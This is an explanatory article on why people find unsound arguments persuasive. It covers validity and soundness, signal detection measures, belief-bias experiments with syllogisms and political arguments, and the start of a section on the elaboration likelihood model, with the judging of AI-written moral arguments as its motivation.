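# Why People Find Unsound Arguments Convincing: Persuasiveness, Logical Soundness and the Judging of AI Moral Arguments

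## What makes an argument sound and what makes it persuasive

An argument, in the logician's sense, is a set of statements in which some (the premises) serve as reasons for another (the conclusion). Philosophers since Aristotle have studied arguments mostly by asking whether the premises support the conclusion. In the twentieth century, psychologists began to study what makes a reader accept an argument. People often accept faulty arguments and reject faultless ones, and they do so in fairly regular ways. For instance, they agree more readily when they already believe the conclusion or when the speaker sounds sure. This has become a practical problem too, because AI systems now write moral arguments that people have to judge.

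### Validity, soundness and strength

An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. A valid argument can have false premises. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, all toasters are gold and all gold things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true.

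An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. An example is "All popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope." During his papacy, both premises and the conclusion were true, but the argument was invalid because a man can live at the Vatican without being pope. The usual way to expose such a fault is to keep the form and change the words, as in "Basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball."

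Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, which makes some everyday arguments hard to assess because people leave premises out. "He lied to her, so he wronged her" is invalid as it stands. Adding the premise that every lie wrongs the person who hears it makes the argument valid, but many people would dispute that premise. Anyone who judges a moral argument has to decide what its author left unsaid, and the verdict can depend on that decision.

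Many good arguments are not meant to guarantee their conclusions. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines an inductive argument as one whose author holds only that the premises give some grounds for the conclusion. Argument strength is the amount of support that premises give when they fall short of a guarantee. For example, "Nearly all of this charity's past projects wasted their money, so the next one will too" is invalid but may still be quite strong.

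Persuasiveness, by contrast, concerns how readers respond to an argument. It can mean how far the argument changes a reader's belief or how convincing readers rate it, and the two can differ. Part of the effect may come from cues, which are features of a message or its source that affect acceptance without being part of the argument, such as the author's title or a confident tone. Relying on a cue is sometimes sensible, if the cue happens to accompany good arguments.

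### Four moral arguments

The table crosses validity with the believability of the conclusion.

| | Conclusion most people believe | Conclusion most people reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Whatever causes a child pain is wrong. Beating a child for fun causes the child pain. Therefore beating a child for fun is wrong. | Whatever causes a child pain is wrong. Vaccinating a child causes the child pain. Therefore vaccinating a child is wrong. |
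| **Invalid** | Everyone who deserves prison has done something wrong. Everyone who kills for money has done something wrong. Therefore everyone who kills for money deserves prison. | Everyone who deserves prison has done something wrong. Everyone who breaks a promise to a friend has done something wrong. Therefore everyone who breaks a promise to a friend deserves prison. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form and the same first premise, so a reader who went by logic alone would give both the same verdict on validity. The arguments in the bottom row have the same form as the basketball argument. Having done wrong may be necessary for deserving prison, but the premises don't establish that it is sufficient. This fault is easy to see in the argument about the broken promise but harder to notice in the one about the contract killer, because most readers would accept that conclusion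 without any argument. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for this tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

Both arguments in the top row are valid, so someone who thinks vaccination is permissible has to reject a premise of the argument against it. The obvious choice is the first, because some pain is for the child's good. The argument about beating rests on the same premise, so it is also unsound, even though it is valid and its conclusion is true. None of the four arguments is sound, but a hurried reader would accept the two in the left-hand column.

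### Why soundness is hard to check in ethics

Checking the form of the vaccination argument takes no moral knowledge, and a computer could do it. But only one of its premises, that an injection hurts, is a factual claim. The other, that everything that hurts a child is wrong, is a moral claim, and the counterexample that refutes it (vaccination hurts and is not wrong) is itself a moral judgment. The counterexample works here only because nearly everybody shares that judgment.

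People who agree on the facts often still disagree about what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* takes capital punishment as an example. Two people can agree that executions deter nobody and still disagree about whether the state may carry them out, because one of them thinks some crimes deserve death whatever the consequences. However, there is considerable evidence that people everywhere share a small set of core values, including fairness, loyalty and the avoidance of harm, though they interpret these values differently and rank them differently when they conflict.

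*Evaluating Arguments*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents two arguments about Baby Theresa, an infant born without most of her brain, whose organs might have gone to other children. The first argues that doctors ought to transplant the organs because we ought to benefit people when we can do so without harming anyone. The second counts against the transplant, on the principle that it is wrong to use people merely as means. If their conclusions contradict each other, the two arguments cannot both be sound, but logic alone cannot settle which, if either, is sound. That depends on which principle is true, or on whether one of them really applies to the case.

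Philosophers' own arguments run into the same difficulty. One that goes back to David Hume holds that moral judgments by themselves give us some motivation to act, that beliefs by themselves never do, and that moral judgments are therefore not beliefs. Moral knowledge would require some moral judgments to be beliefs, so on this argument there is no moral knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the argument's form as plainly valid, then describes philosophers' objections to every premise.

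Experts may not be able to settle which moral arguments are sound. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but Cholbi, a philosopher who has written on moral expertise, argues that the conditions for counting as a moral expert are not independent of moral theory, so people who disagree about ethics may well disagree about whom to ask. Moral questions may still have true answers, and some moral disputes may come down to unsettled facts about religion or economics, or to personal bias. But an experimenter who wants to mark people's verdicts right or wrong needs an agreed answer key. One exists for validity, but for the soundness of a moral argument it exists only in the easier cases, where a premise contains a plain factual error or almost everyone rejects the principle.

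### What experiments measure

Researchers who study how people respond to arguments have settled on three kinds of measurement.

To rate an argument's validity is to judge its form. In *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, Heit and Rotello (2005) asked students to assume that the statements above a line were true and to say whether the statement below it must then be true.

When people rate how convincing an argument is, they are judging its effect. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people marked arguments for fallacies and scored each one from 1 (not convincing at all) to 5 (extremely convincing). Some people tend to give higher scores than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's scores against that person's own average.

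Actual change of belief requires a measurement before and another after. The researchers in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a proposition on a scale from 0 to 100, let a persuader talk to them, and asked again. The persuader argued for the proposition if the person had started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The score is

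(b_post − b_pre) × s,

where b_pre and b_post are the two answers and s is 1 for a persuader in favour and −1 for one against. Someone who goes from 30 to 42 scores +12, and someone who goes from 70 down to 61 scores +9. Movement also comes in degrees that a single number can hide. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, separates full reversals from modified views and from mere concessions that the other side has a point.

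A result on one of these measures need not hold for another. Readers judging validity are asked to assume the premises are true, while readers judging convincingness normally are not, so the toaster argument can get the highest validity rating without convincing anyone. Someone who already agrees with a conclusion can also find the argument for it excellent without changing their view at all. This is a good reason to have persuaders argue against people's starting positions, as in the study just described, because everyone then has at least half the scale to move along.

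The gap between soundness and persuasiveness seems to be wider for moral questions. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, against it, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision somewhat more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. They also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. A high rating for a moral reason may therefore reflect the rater's existing position more than the reason's effect on them.

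People's ratings of a speaker can also change without a matching change in their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of AI systems that asked people for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently lead to corresponding changes in what people decided to donate.

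The measures are still related. In a meta-analysis of 40 cases, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) found a moderate correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for imprecise measurement. But a correlation across people does not show that the better-rated message works better. Suppose that three people read argument P, rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and move 2, 4 and 6 points towards its conclusion. Three others read argument Q, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and move 3, 5 and 7 points. Across the six people, the correlation between rating and movement is 0.83. Yet P has the higher average rating, 6 against 5, while Q moves its readers further on average, 5 points against 4.

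### Telling good from bad, and being ready to say yes

Even when people rate only validity, which has an answer key, raw acceptance rates mislead. Suppose two readers judge the same set of arguments, half of them valid. Reader A accepts 80% of the valid arguments and 40% of the invalid ones, while Reader B accepts 60% and 20%. Reader A recognises more of the valid arguments, but Reader B rejects more of the invalid ones, so neither acceptance rate on its own shows which reader is the better judge.

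Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, can describe how readers judge validity. Each argument feels valid to the reader to some degree. Valid arguments feel more valid on average, but both kinds vary, and some invalid arguments feel more valid than some valid ones. The reader calls an argument valid when this feeling passes a cut-off, the criterion. Readers can therefore differ in two ways. One is discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average feelings for valid and invalid arguments, in units of standard deviation. The other is response bias, or c, the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point between the two groups of feelings.

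Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, here the share of valid arguments the reader accepts, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of invalid arguments the reader accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84.

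| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reader B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

The two readers tell valid from invalid arguments equally well. Reader A is just readier to say yes: a negative c means a lenient cut-off and a positive c a strict one. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the reading.)

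If some cue, such as a distinguished author's name, turned a reader like B into a reader like A, acceptance of invalid arguments would double, from 20% to 40%. Acceptance of valid arguments would also rise, so a study that tested only invalid arguments might wrongly conclude that the name had damaged people's reasoning. The right remedy depends on whether a cue changes people's willingness to accept arguments or their ability to tell valid ones from invalid ones. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which different explanations of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Someone whose job is to keep bad arguments out still has good reason to worry about a doubled error rate, whatever its cause.

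The percentage of correct answers is not a reliable measure of how well people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test, one with a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, the other with .98 and .50. The first gets 84% right and the second 74%, yet both have about the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 2. The percentage is even less informative when most of the arguments are of one kind. Annotators in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* labelled about 87% of the arguments fallacious, so a person who called all of them fallacious without reading them would match about 87% of the labels.

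The formula for d′ assumes that the feelings follow a normal curve for both valid and invalid arguments, and that the two curves have the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the cut-off, although it is meant to be independent of it. Researchers need graded ratings to check for this, because yes-or-no answers cannot reveal it. They can also avoid the cut-off by showing two arguments side by side and asking which is valid, since a general readiness to say yes does not affect that choice. However, a cue that only one of the two arguments has can still influence it.

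Nobody can compute H or F without knowing which arguments are sound. For most moral arguments, people disagree about that, so d′ for soundness has no value that all sides would accept.

### Dissociation

A dissociation here is a case where a feature changes how persuasive an argument is without changing its soundness, or the reverse. A confident tone may help the vaccination argument win over a few more readers, but its premise is still false. Starting the argument about beating with "Whatever causes a child pain for no good reason is wrong" would repair it, but most readers would probably find it no more convincing than before. The two properties can still be related, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though a person can gain weight without growing taller.

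Similarly, people rate the same arguments differently depending on what they are asked. In *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, Rips (2001) had people judge one set of arguments for either deductive correctness or inductive strength. The argument "Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, therefore Jill rolls in the mud" was valid but odd. "Jill rolls in the mud, therefore Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty" was invalid but natural. People judging correctness favoured arguments like the first, while people judging strength favoured arguments like the second. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

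Heit and Rotello noted that people asked about strength may have drawn on what they know about mud, while people asked about correctness may have set it aside. So they replaced the content with letters ("Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D") and gave the arguments to 80 students, half of whom judged validity and half strength. The students judging validity accepted 89% of the valid arguments and 22% of the invalid ones, while those judging strength accepted 93% and 55%. Average d′ was 1.68 for validity and 0.93 for strength, and a second experiment, with arguments about birds, mammals and fruit, gave 1.69 and 0.78. The students judging strength were more lenient, but they also separated valid from invalid arguments less sharply, which a shift of the cut-off alone would not produce. Their lower d′ is not necessarily a failing, because an invalid argument can be strong, and calculating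 d′ this way treats some reasonable "strong" verdicts as errors.

However, two patterns of answers do not prove that people use two kinds of thinking. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested a large set of models against three sets of data from experiments of this type and could reject every model with two underlying dimensions. The only testable model that fitted all three sets had a single dimension of argument strength, with separate cut-offs for the two questions. In that model, people base both ratings on one sense of how good an argument is. The mud arguments, whose order flips between the two questions, fit this model only if readers bring different background knowledge to each question, a possibility Heit and Rotello had pointed out.

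## Belief bias: accepting arguments because their conclusions are believable

People tend not to look for faults in an argument whose conclusion they already believe, such as that contract killers deserve prison. Psychologists have studied this leniency since the 1920s, mostly with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how three categories overlap ("No A are B, some C are B, so some C are not A"). A syllogism's validity doesn't depend on what the categories are. An experimenter can therefore use the same form with different words, making the conclusion believable in one version and absurd in another, and measure how much the words affect people's verdicts.

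### The cigarette syllogisms

Much of the early evidence was weak. Some experimenters worded their problems badly, and others had people rate believability and validity in the same session, so one answer could influence the other. People also often take "All A are B" to mean that all B are A. Someone who misreads a premise this way can reason correctly from it and still give the wrong answer. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, avoided this problem by using only premises that mean the same when their terms are swapped. For example, "No cigarettes are cheap" means the same as "No cheap things are cigarettes."

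In their first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic read four passages of about 80 words each, written like current-affairs articles on subjects such as smoking and police dogs. Each passage contained two premises. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion followed from it. Without the padding, and in slightly simpler words, the smoking problems were these:

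| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

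The invalid argument on the left has the same premises as the valid one on the right. Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow from them, because the premises would also hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

Each student judged one problem of each type, always on a different subject. Evans and colleagues then ran two more experiments. In the second, with 64 students, one group saw only the bare premises and another did not have to explain its answers, and neither change made a significant difference. In the third, with 32 students, the instructions stressed that the answer should be "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. These are the percentages of conclusions that students accepted:

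| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion exactly as often as the valid one. When logic and belief conflicted, they answered correctly 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

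Believability also mattered more for invalid arguments, raising their acceptance by 84, 53 and 61 percentage points in the three experiments, compared with 46, 24 and 38 for valid ones. Equivalently, validity made more difference to students when the conclusion was unbelievable. This interaction was statistically significant in the first two experiments and fell just short in the third (p = .067). Most theories of belief bias proposed over the next quarter of a century were attempts to explain it.

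Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations. Students who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion tended to cite the premises, while those who rejected it tended to bring up irrelevant information. Some explanations looked like reasoning from the premises and others like justifications for a decision already made, but it is hard to tell them apart from a transcript.

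### Checking harder, or misunderstanding the question

One explanation, called selective scrutiny, is that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. In its strict form, it predicts that validity makes no difference when the conclusion is believable. That fits the first experiment, but in the second and third, students accepted believable conclusions 20 and 24 percentage points more often when the argument was valid, so they must have done some checking.

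Another explanation is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises of the invalid cigarette arguments are consistent with the conclusions but don't prove them. Students who don't see that they should reject a conclusion that only might be true may decide such cases by belief. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) treats this "misinterpreted necessity" and selective scrutiny as the two main explanations. Evans and colleagues had suggested both, along with a third possibility. In the Evans study, the believable conclusions scored close to the top of a seven-point believability scale, but the unbelievable ones were on average only a point below the middle. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" is doubtful rather than absurd, so students may have felt a weaker pull to reject it than to accept its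 believable counterpart.

Later theories described the checking in more detail. According to the theory of mental models, a reader imagines a situation in which the premises are true and checks whether the conclusion holds in it. If it holds but sounds wrong, the reader looks for a counterexample, such as the world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. If the conclusion is believable, the reader stops at the first situation. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues, based on how long people spend inspecting the parts of a problem, that they instead process belief and logic in parallel, notice when the two conflict and then need time to resolve the conflict.

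Nearly all these theories predict that people will tell valid from invalid arguments better when they find the conclusion unbelievable. One theory predicts that they will do worse, because strange content is harder to handle. If most of the theories are right, believable conclusions make people worse at judging arguments. But the interaction between validity and believability can also appear when believable conclusions only make people more willing to accept an argument, without making them worse at judging it.

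### Whether belief makes people worse judges

Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1 and a neutral cut-off, and so accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the reader lowers the cut-off by one standard deviation for believable conclusions, acceptance rises to 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. d′ is still 1, and the gap shrinks only because acceptance of valid arguments was already high and had less room to rise. A researcher who compared the gaps would find an interaction between logic and belief, and might wrongly conclude that believable conclusions had made the reader worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

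Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that three decades of research had made this mistake. They asked people for their confidence as well as their verdicts. These ratings let them plot the acceptance of valid arguments against the acceptance of invalid ones at several levels of strictness, from "count only the most confident yes" to "count everything except the most confident no", which gives a curve called a receiver operating characteristic. Believable and unbelievable arguments would lie on different curves if believability changed how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but at different places on the same curve if it changed only their readiness to say yes. Dube and colleagues found the same curve, with the believable arguments further along it. They also objected that the usual analysis wrongly assumes the curve is a straight line.

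Dube and colleagues' claim does not fully account for the 1983 results, because the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions remains when d′ is calculated from the acceptance rates. In the second experiment of Evans and colleagues, d′ is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, and in the third it is 0.90 and 1.63. Dube and colleagues would answer that the simple formula for d′ requires equal spreads, and that the spreads differed in their data. On this view, nobody could trust the older experiments without repeating them and collecting confidence ratings.

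Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 993 people, using the original answers rather than the published averages. In every study, people had judged syllogisms on a six-step scale from "sure it is invalid" to "sure it is valid". The researchers suspected that averaging had distorted earlier results. They give an example of two people who both have a d′ of 1, one strict (accepting 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments) and the other lenient (84% and 50%). Averaging their rates first gives 57% and 28%, and a d′ of 0.76, which is below the true value for both. So the researchers fitted a model that allowed people, syllogisms and studies to differ.

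In that model the spreads were about equal, so the simple formula is usually good enough. But the central claim of Dube and colleagues held up. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and a difference of practically zero was about seven times more credible after the data than before. The plausible ranges (0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83) still allow for a small difference. The low level of both values is perhaps more sobering. With a d′ of about 0.65 and a neutral cut-off, a person would judge about 63% of syllogisms correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

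Trippas and colleagues leave the question open, because an average of zero can hide opposite effects. In one of the studies, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, while the rest showed little difference (0.49 and 0.55). Some people may check arguments more carefully when they find the conclusions unbelievable. That might also partly explain the gap in the 1983 data. However, those experiments gave each student only one or two problems of each type, and pooling such answers across students can distort d′ in either direction when one set of answers varies more than the other.

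### A lower bar, or an argument that feels stronger

If belief does not change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, it could still affect their judgments in two ways. People may hold an argument with a believable conclusion to a lower standard, or they may apply the same standard but feel that the argument is more valid, whether or not it is. The usual signal detection model cannot separate these accounts when one person judges a mixture of believable and unbelievable arguments, because lowering the standard by some amount and raising the feeling of validity by the same amount produce identical answers. Trippas and colleagues therefore do not choose between them.

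People may accept arguments with believable conclusions because those arguments feel stronger, or because they set a lower cut-off for accepting them. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, separated these explanations by giving some people only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. They had presented the idea in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (2017), with 117 students in Sydney. The students judged arguments such as "No beers are krabbers, some krabbers are drinks, so some drinks are not beers." The nonsense word kept the premises from being believable or unbelievable in themselves. If believable conclusions only make arguments feel stronger, each group should set its cut-off somewhere in the middle of the feelings it gets, because it has no other kind of conclusion for comparison. The two groups should then accept arguments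 at the same rates.

People who saw only believable conclusions accepted 82% of valid arguments and 58% of invalid ones, while people who saw only unbelievable conclusions accepted 75% and 34%. A third group saw both kinds. They accepted 83% of valid arguments and 56% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and 71% and 37% when it was unbelievable. The researchers fitted a model that treated the verdict and the later confidence rating as two steps. Forcing the cut-off for accepting an argument to be the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions made the model fit much worse, while forcing the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments to be the same made almost no difference. They concluded that people require less evidence to accept an argument when they find its conclusion believable.

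This is good evidence for the lower bar, but it depends on an assumption about how people set that bar. Students may bring to an experiment their own idea of what a convincing argument feels like and not adjust it to the arguments they see. If so, a group that saw only believable conclusions would accept more of them even though its bar was no lower. The finding of equal discriminability also depends on the model and the confidence ratings. From the acceptance rates alone, d′ for the two separate groups would be 0.71 and 1.09. The meta-analysis is stronger support for the claim that belief does not change discriminability on average, and the experiment with separate groups is mainly evidence about what belief changes instead.

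What might help depends on which account is right. Someone who applies a lower standard to arguments with believable conclusions can in principle be told to raise it. But if a believable conclusion makes the argument feel more valid, the person already thinks they are applying a fair standard and has nothing obvious to correct.

### Syllogisms with political conclusions

People seem to defend conclusions that fit their politics when they judge arguments. Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson (2023) gave political and non-political syllogisms to a nationally representative sample of 1,005 Swedes. Participants did better on the political syllogisms when the correct answer suited their ideology, especially on asylum for refugees, climate change, gender-neutral education and the marketisation of schools. Ideology did not predict how well they did on the non-political ones.

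*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports four studies with similar results. Political orientation affected judgments of syllogisms about politics but not of others, and attitudes to the environment had a similar effect in the fourth study. The researchers also offered money for correct answers, but the bias was just as strong. People who gave partisan answers just to show which side they were on, or who hadn't made the effort to work the problem out, should have done better when paid for correct answers. The lack of improvement suggests that many participants believed their answers, though a larger bonus might have worked.

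Catching more of an opponent's bad arguments does not by itself show better judgement. A liberal who rejects conservative arguments more readily across the board will catch more of the invalid ones but also reject more of the valid ones. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) studied ideological belief bias among American liberals and conservatives, with 924 people in the first study. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, announced the results by saying that people become better at identifying flawed logic when it comes from the other side. But Gampa and colleagues describe two errors, accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions and rejecting good arguments for doubtful ones, and a shift of the cut-off alone would produce both. Showing that liberals and conservatives are also more discerning about each other's arguments would require d′, which measures how well people tell valid arguments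 from invalid ones.

### Arguments people meet outside the laboratory

Unlike syllogisms, most arguments about politics or ethics run for several sentences and support their conclusion without proving it, so a researcher has to decide what makes one better than another. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) used a narrow test, asking students whether the reason supported the claim in one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. One of the bad arguments was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. Wolfe and Kurby call an argument "sound" when its reason is relevant to its claim, which is a much weaker requirement than being valid and having true premises.

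Their first experiment had 40 students who held definite views on both subjects. Students told relevant from irrelevant reasons about equally well whether or not they agreed with the claim. But they were more willing to call an argument acceptable if they agreed with its claim, however relevant the reason was. A second experiment with 118 students found the same, and students with no strong view did no better at the task than those who had one. These results match the pattern in the syllogism meta-analysis, this time with arguments in ordinary language on subjects that people care about. Belief bias may not be a single trait, however. Wolfe and Kurby cite research by Thompson and Evans in which people's belief bias on syllogisms did not predict their bias on everyday arguments.

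The largest effects of belief come from experiments where people rate how good an argument is. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and then had them rate one short argument about each claim. In two of the three experiments, the arguments were either good or bad. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that the good ones gave statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and other rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the experiments, 49 people compared the arguments side by side, to check that readers saw the good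 ones as better.

People rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but they also rated arguments on their own side higher. According to Hedrih, belief had about three times as large an effect as quality. Asking people for their beliefs first might have suggested that beliefs were relevant, so half the people in the second experiment rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

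Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, repeated the procedure with 152 people, using two kinds of bad argument. Appeals to authority relied on a prominent person's agreement. One defended legal abortion on the ground that Joe Biden, then president, supported it. Inconsistent arguments put evidence against their conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it. An argument for legal abortion would say that abortions protect women's health, then that they promote the idea that human lives are disposable, then that they protect bodily autonomy, and conclude that abortion should stay legal. People rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and appeals to authority lowest, and they again favoured arguments on their own side.

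Hedrih reports that in the third experiment of the 2025 paper, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments on each subject used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning people each preferred the version that matched their politics. Because the evidence in the two versions was almost identical, they can only have been responding to the conclusion or to the order.

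Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a further replication with 112 people, reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones on a six-point scale. Each step on the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, a difference of 1.2 points between the firmest disbeliever and the firmest believer. The researchers had suspected that an argument people agree with calls up other supporting facts from memory, which then seem to be part of the argument. But when they tested what people remembered reading, belief did not have the consistent effect that this explanation needs.

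The "three times" figure compares the largest possible difference in belief with one particular difference in quality, so it describes these arguments and readers, not political argument in general. In the replication, two readers had to be more than three steps apart on the belief scale before their disagreement outweighed the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one (0.68 / 0.20 = 3.4). For people with mild opinions, quality counted for more than belief, and its effect would presumably have been larger if the researchers had written worse bad arguments. It is much better established that belief has a large effect. Both replications come from the original laboratory, but other researchers had found the same tendency long before. In 1997, Stanovich and West found that people's ratings of arguments followed their own beliefs more closely than the quality of the arguments,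 which eight philosophers had checked.

There is less agreement about whether belief affects how well people tell good everyday arguments from bad ones. In the replications, which used average ratings, belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), a conference abstract by Deans-Browne and Singmann, also converted the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts and analysed those with signal detection theory. In that analysis, people told good arguments from bad ones better the more strongly they believed the conclusion. The researchers did not expect this result, which is nearly the reverse of the older finding that people seemed to reason better about syllogisms whose conclusions they disbelieved.

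They suspect that the two analyses differ because one assumes a straight-line relation between belief and rating and the other does not. That is quite likely, since someone who rejects a claim outright may give every argument for it a 1 or a 2. Once the ratings become verdicts, all of those arguments count as "bad" and the difference in quality disappears. Ordinary arguments also have no answer key like the one for syllogisms, so the experimenters divided them into good and bad themselves. Wolfe and Kurby's results suggest that belief doesn't affect discriminability, this analysis suggests that it does, and deciding between them would take more data.

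### Conclusions about right and wrong

Several of the claims in these experiments are at least partly moral. People rated arguments that abortion should be legal, that kneeling during the national anthem is an appropriate form of protest and that "three strikes" laws are an appropriate way to punish reoffenders. Wolfe and Kurby also cite a 1995 experiment by Baron in which people rated one-sided arguments about abortion as better when they agreed with them. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 840 participants in total, in which British adults rated identical arguments about immigration and asylum differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

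None of these experiments isolates moral belief, because the claims mix questions of value with questions of fact. Two people who disagree about "three strikes" laws may disagree about justice, about whether the laws reduce crime, or about both. The syllogism experiments isolate the logic, but they rely on beliefs that everyone shares, such as that cigarettes are addictive, whereas people disagree about many moral conclusions and often feel strongly about them. Any conclusion here about moral arguments is therefore an inference from both sets of experiments rather than a direct result.

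Suppose a reader who already believes that contract killers deserve prison is told that they do because everyone who deserves prison has done something wrong, and so has everyone who kills for money. This argument is invalid. The evidence suggests that the reader is probably about as able to see the fault as someone without an opinion, but considerably more likely to accept the argument. The Sydney students who judged both kinds of argument accepted 56% of the invalid ones when the conclusion was believable and 37% when it was not. If half of the arguments they see are valid, about 60% of the believable arguments they accept are valid, compared with about 66% of the unbelievable ones. Approval from a reader who already agrees is therefore weak evidence that an argument is valid. It was no evidence in the first experiment of Evans and colleagues, where students accepted 92% of both the valid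 and the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Belief in the conclusion is sometimes a reasonable guide, though, and psychologists who take a Bayesian view of argument defend some use of it. A reader who is sure that vaccinating children is permissible can conclude that any valid argument against it has a false premise, even before finding which one. But a reader who is sure that beating a child for fun is wrong can infer very little from that about whether a given argument for that conclusion is sound.

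Readers who dislike a moral argument's conclusion have a reason to look for a bad premise that readers who like it don't have. This matters more in ethics than in the syllogism experiments, where people had to take the premises as given. The arguments against vaccination and against beating share a premise about pain, and a reader who would reject it at once in the argument against vaccination may never examine it in the argument against beating. Such readers might notice the premise if they met it in an argument for something they reject. The experiments above did not test this. Deans-Browne and Singmann came close with their near-identical political arguments, and most people seem to have preferred the version that supported their own side.

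## Central and peripheral routes, and how argument quality is manipulated

A reader with no opinion about a conclusion can still accept a bad argument for it without thinking much about the argument. The elaboration likelihood model is the best-known account of when people think about arguments and what sways them when they don't. The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s to explain contradictory results. In some experiments an expert persuaded people better than a non-expert, in others the expert made no difference, and in a few the expert did worse.

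### Two routes to persuasion

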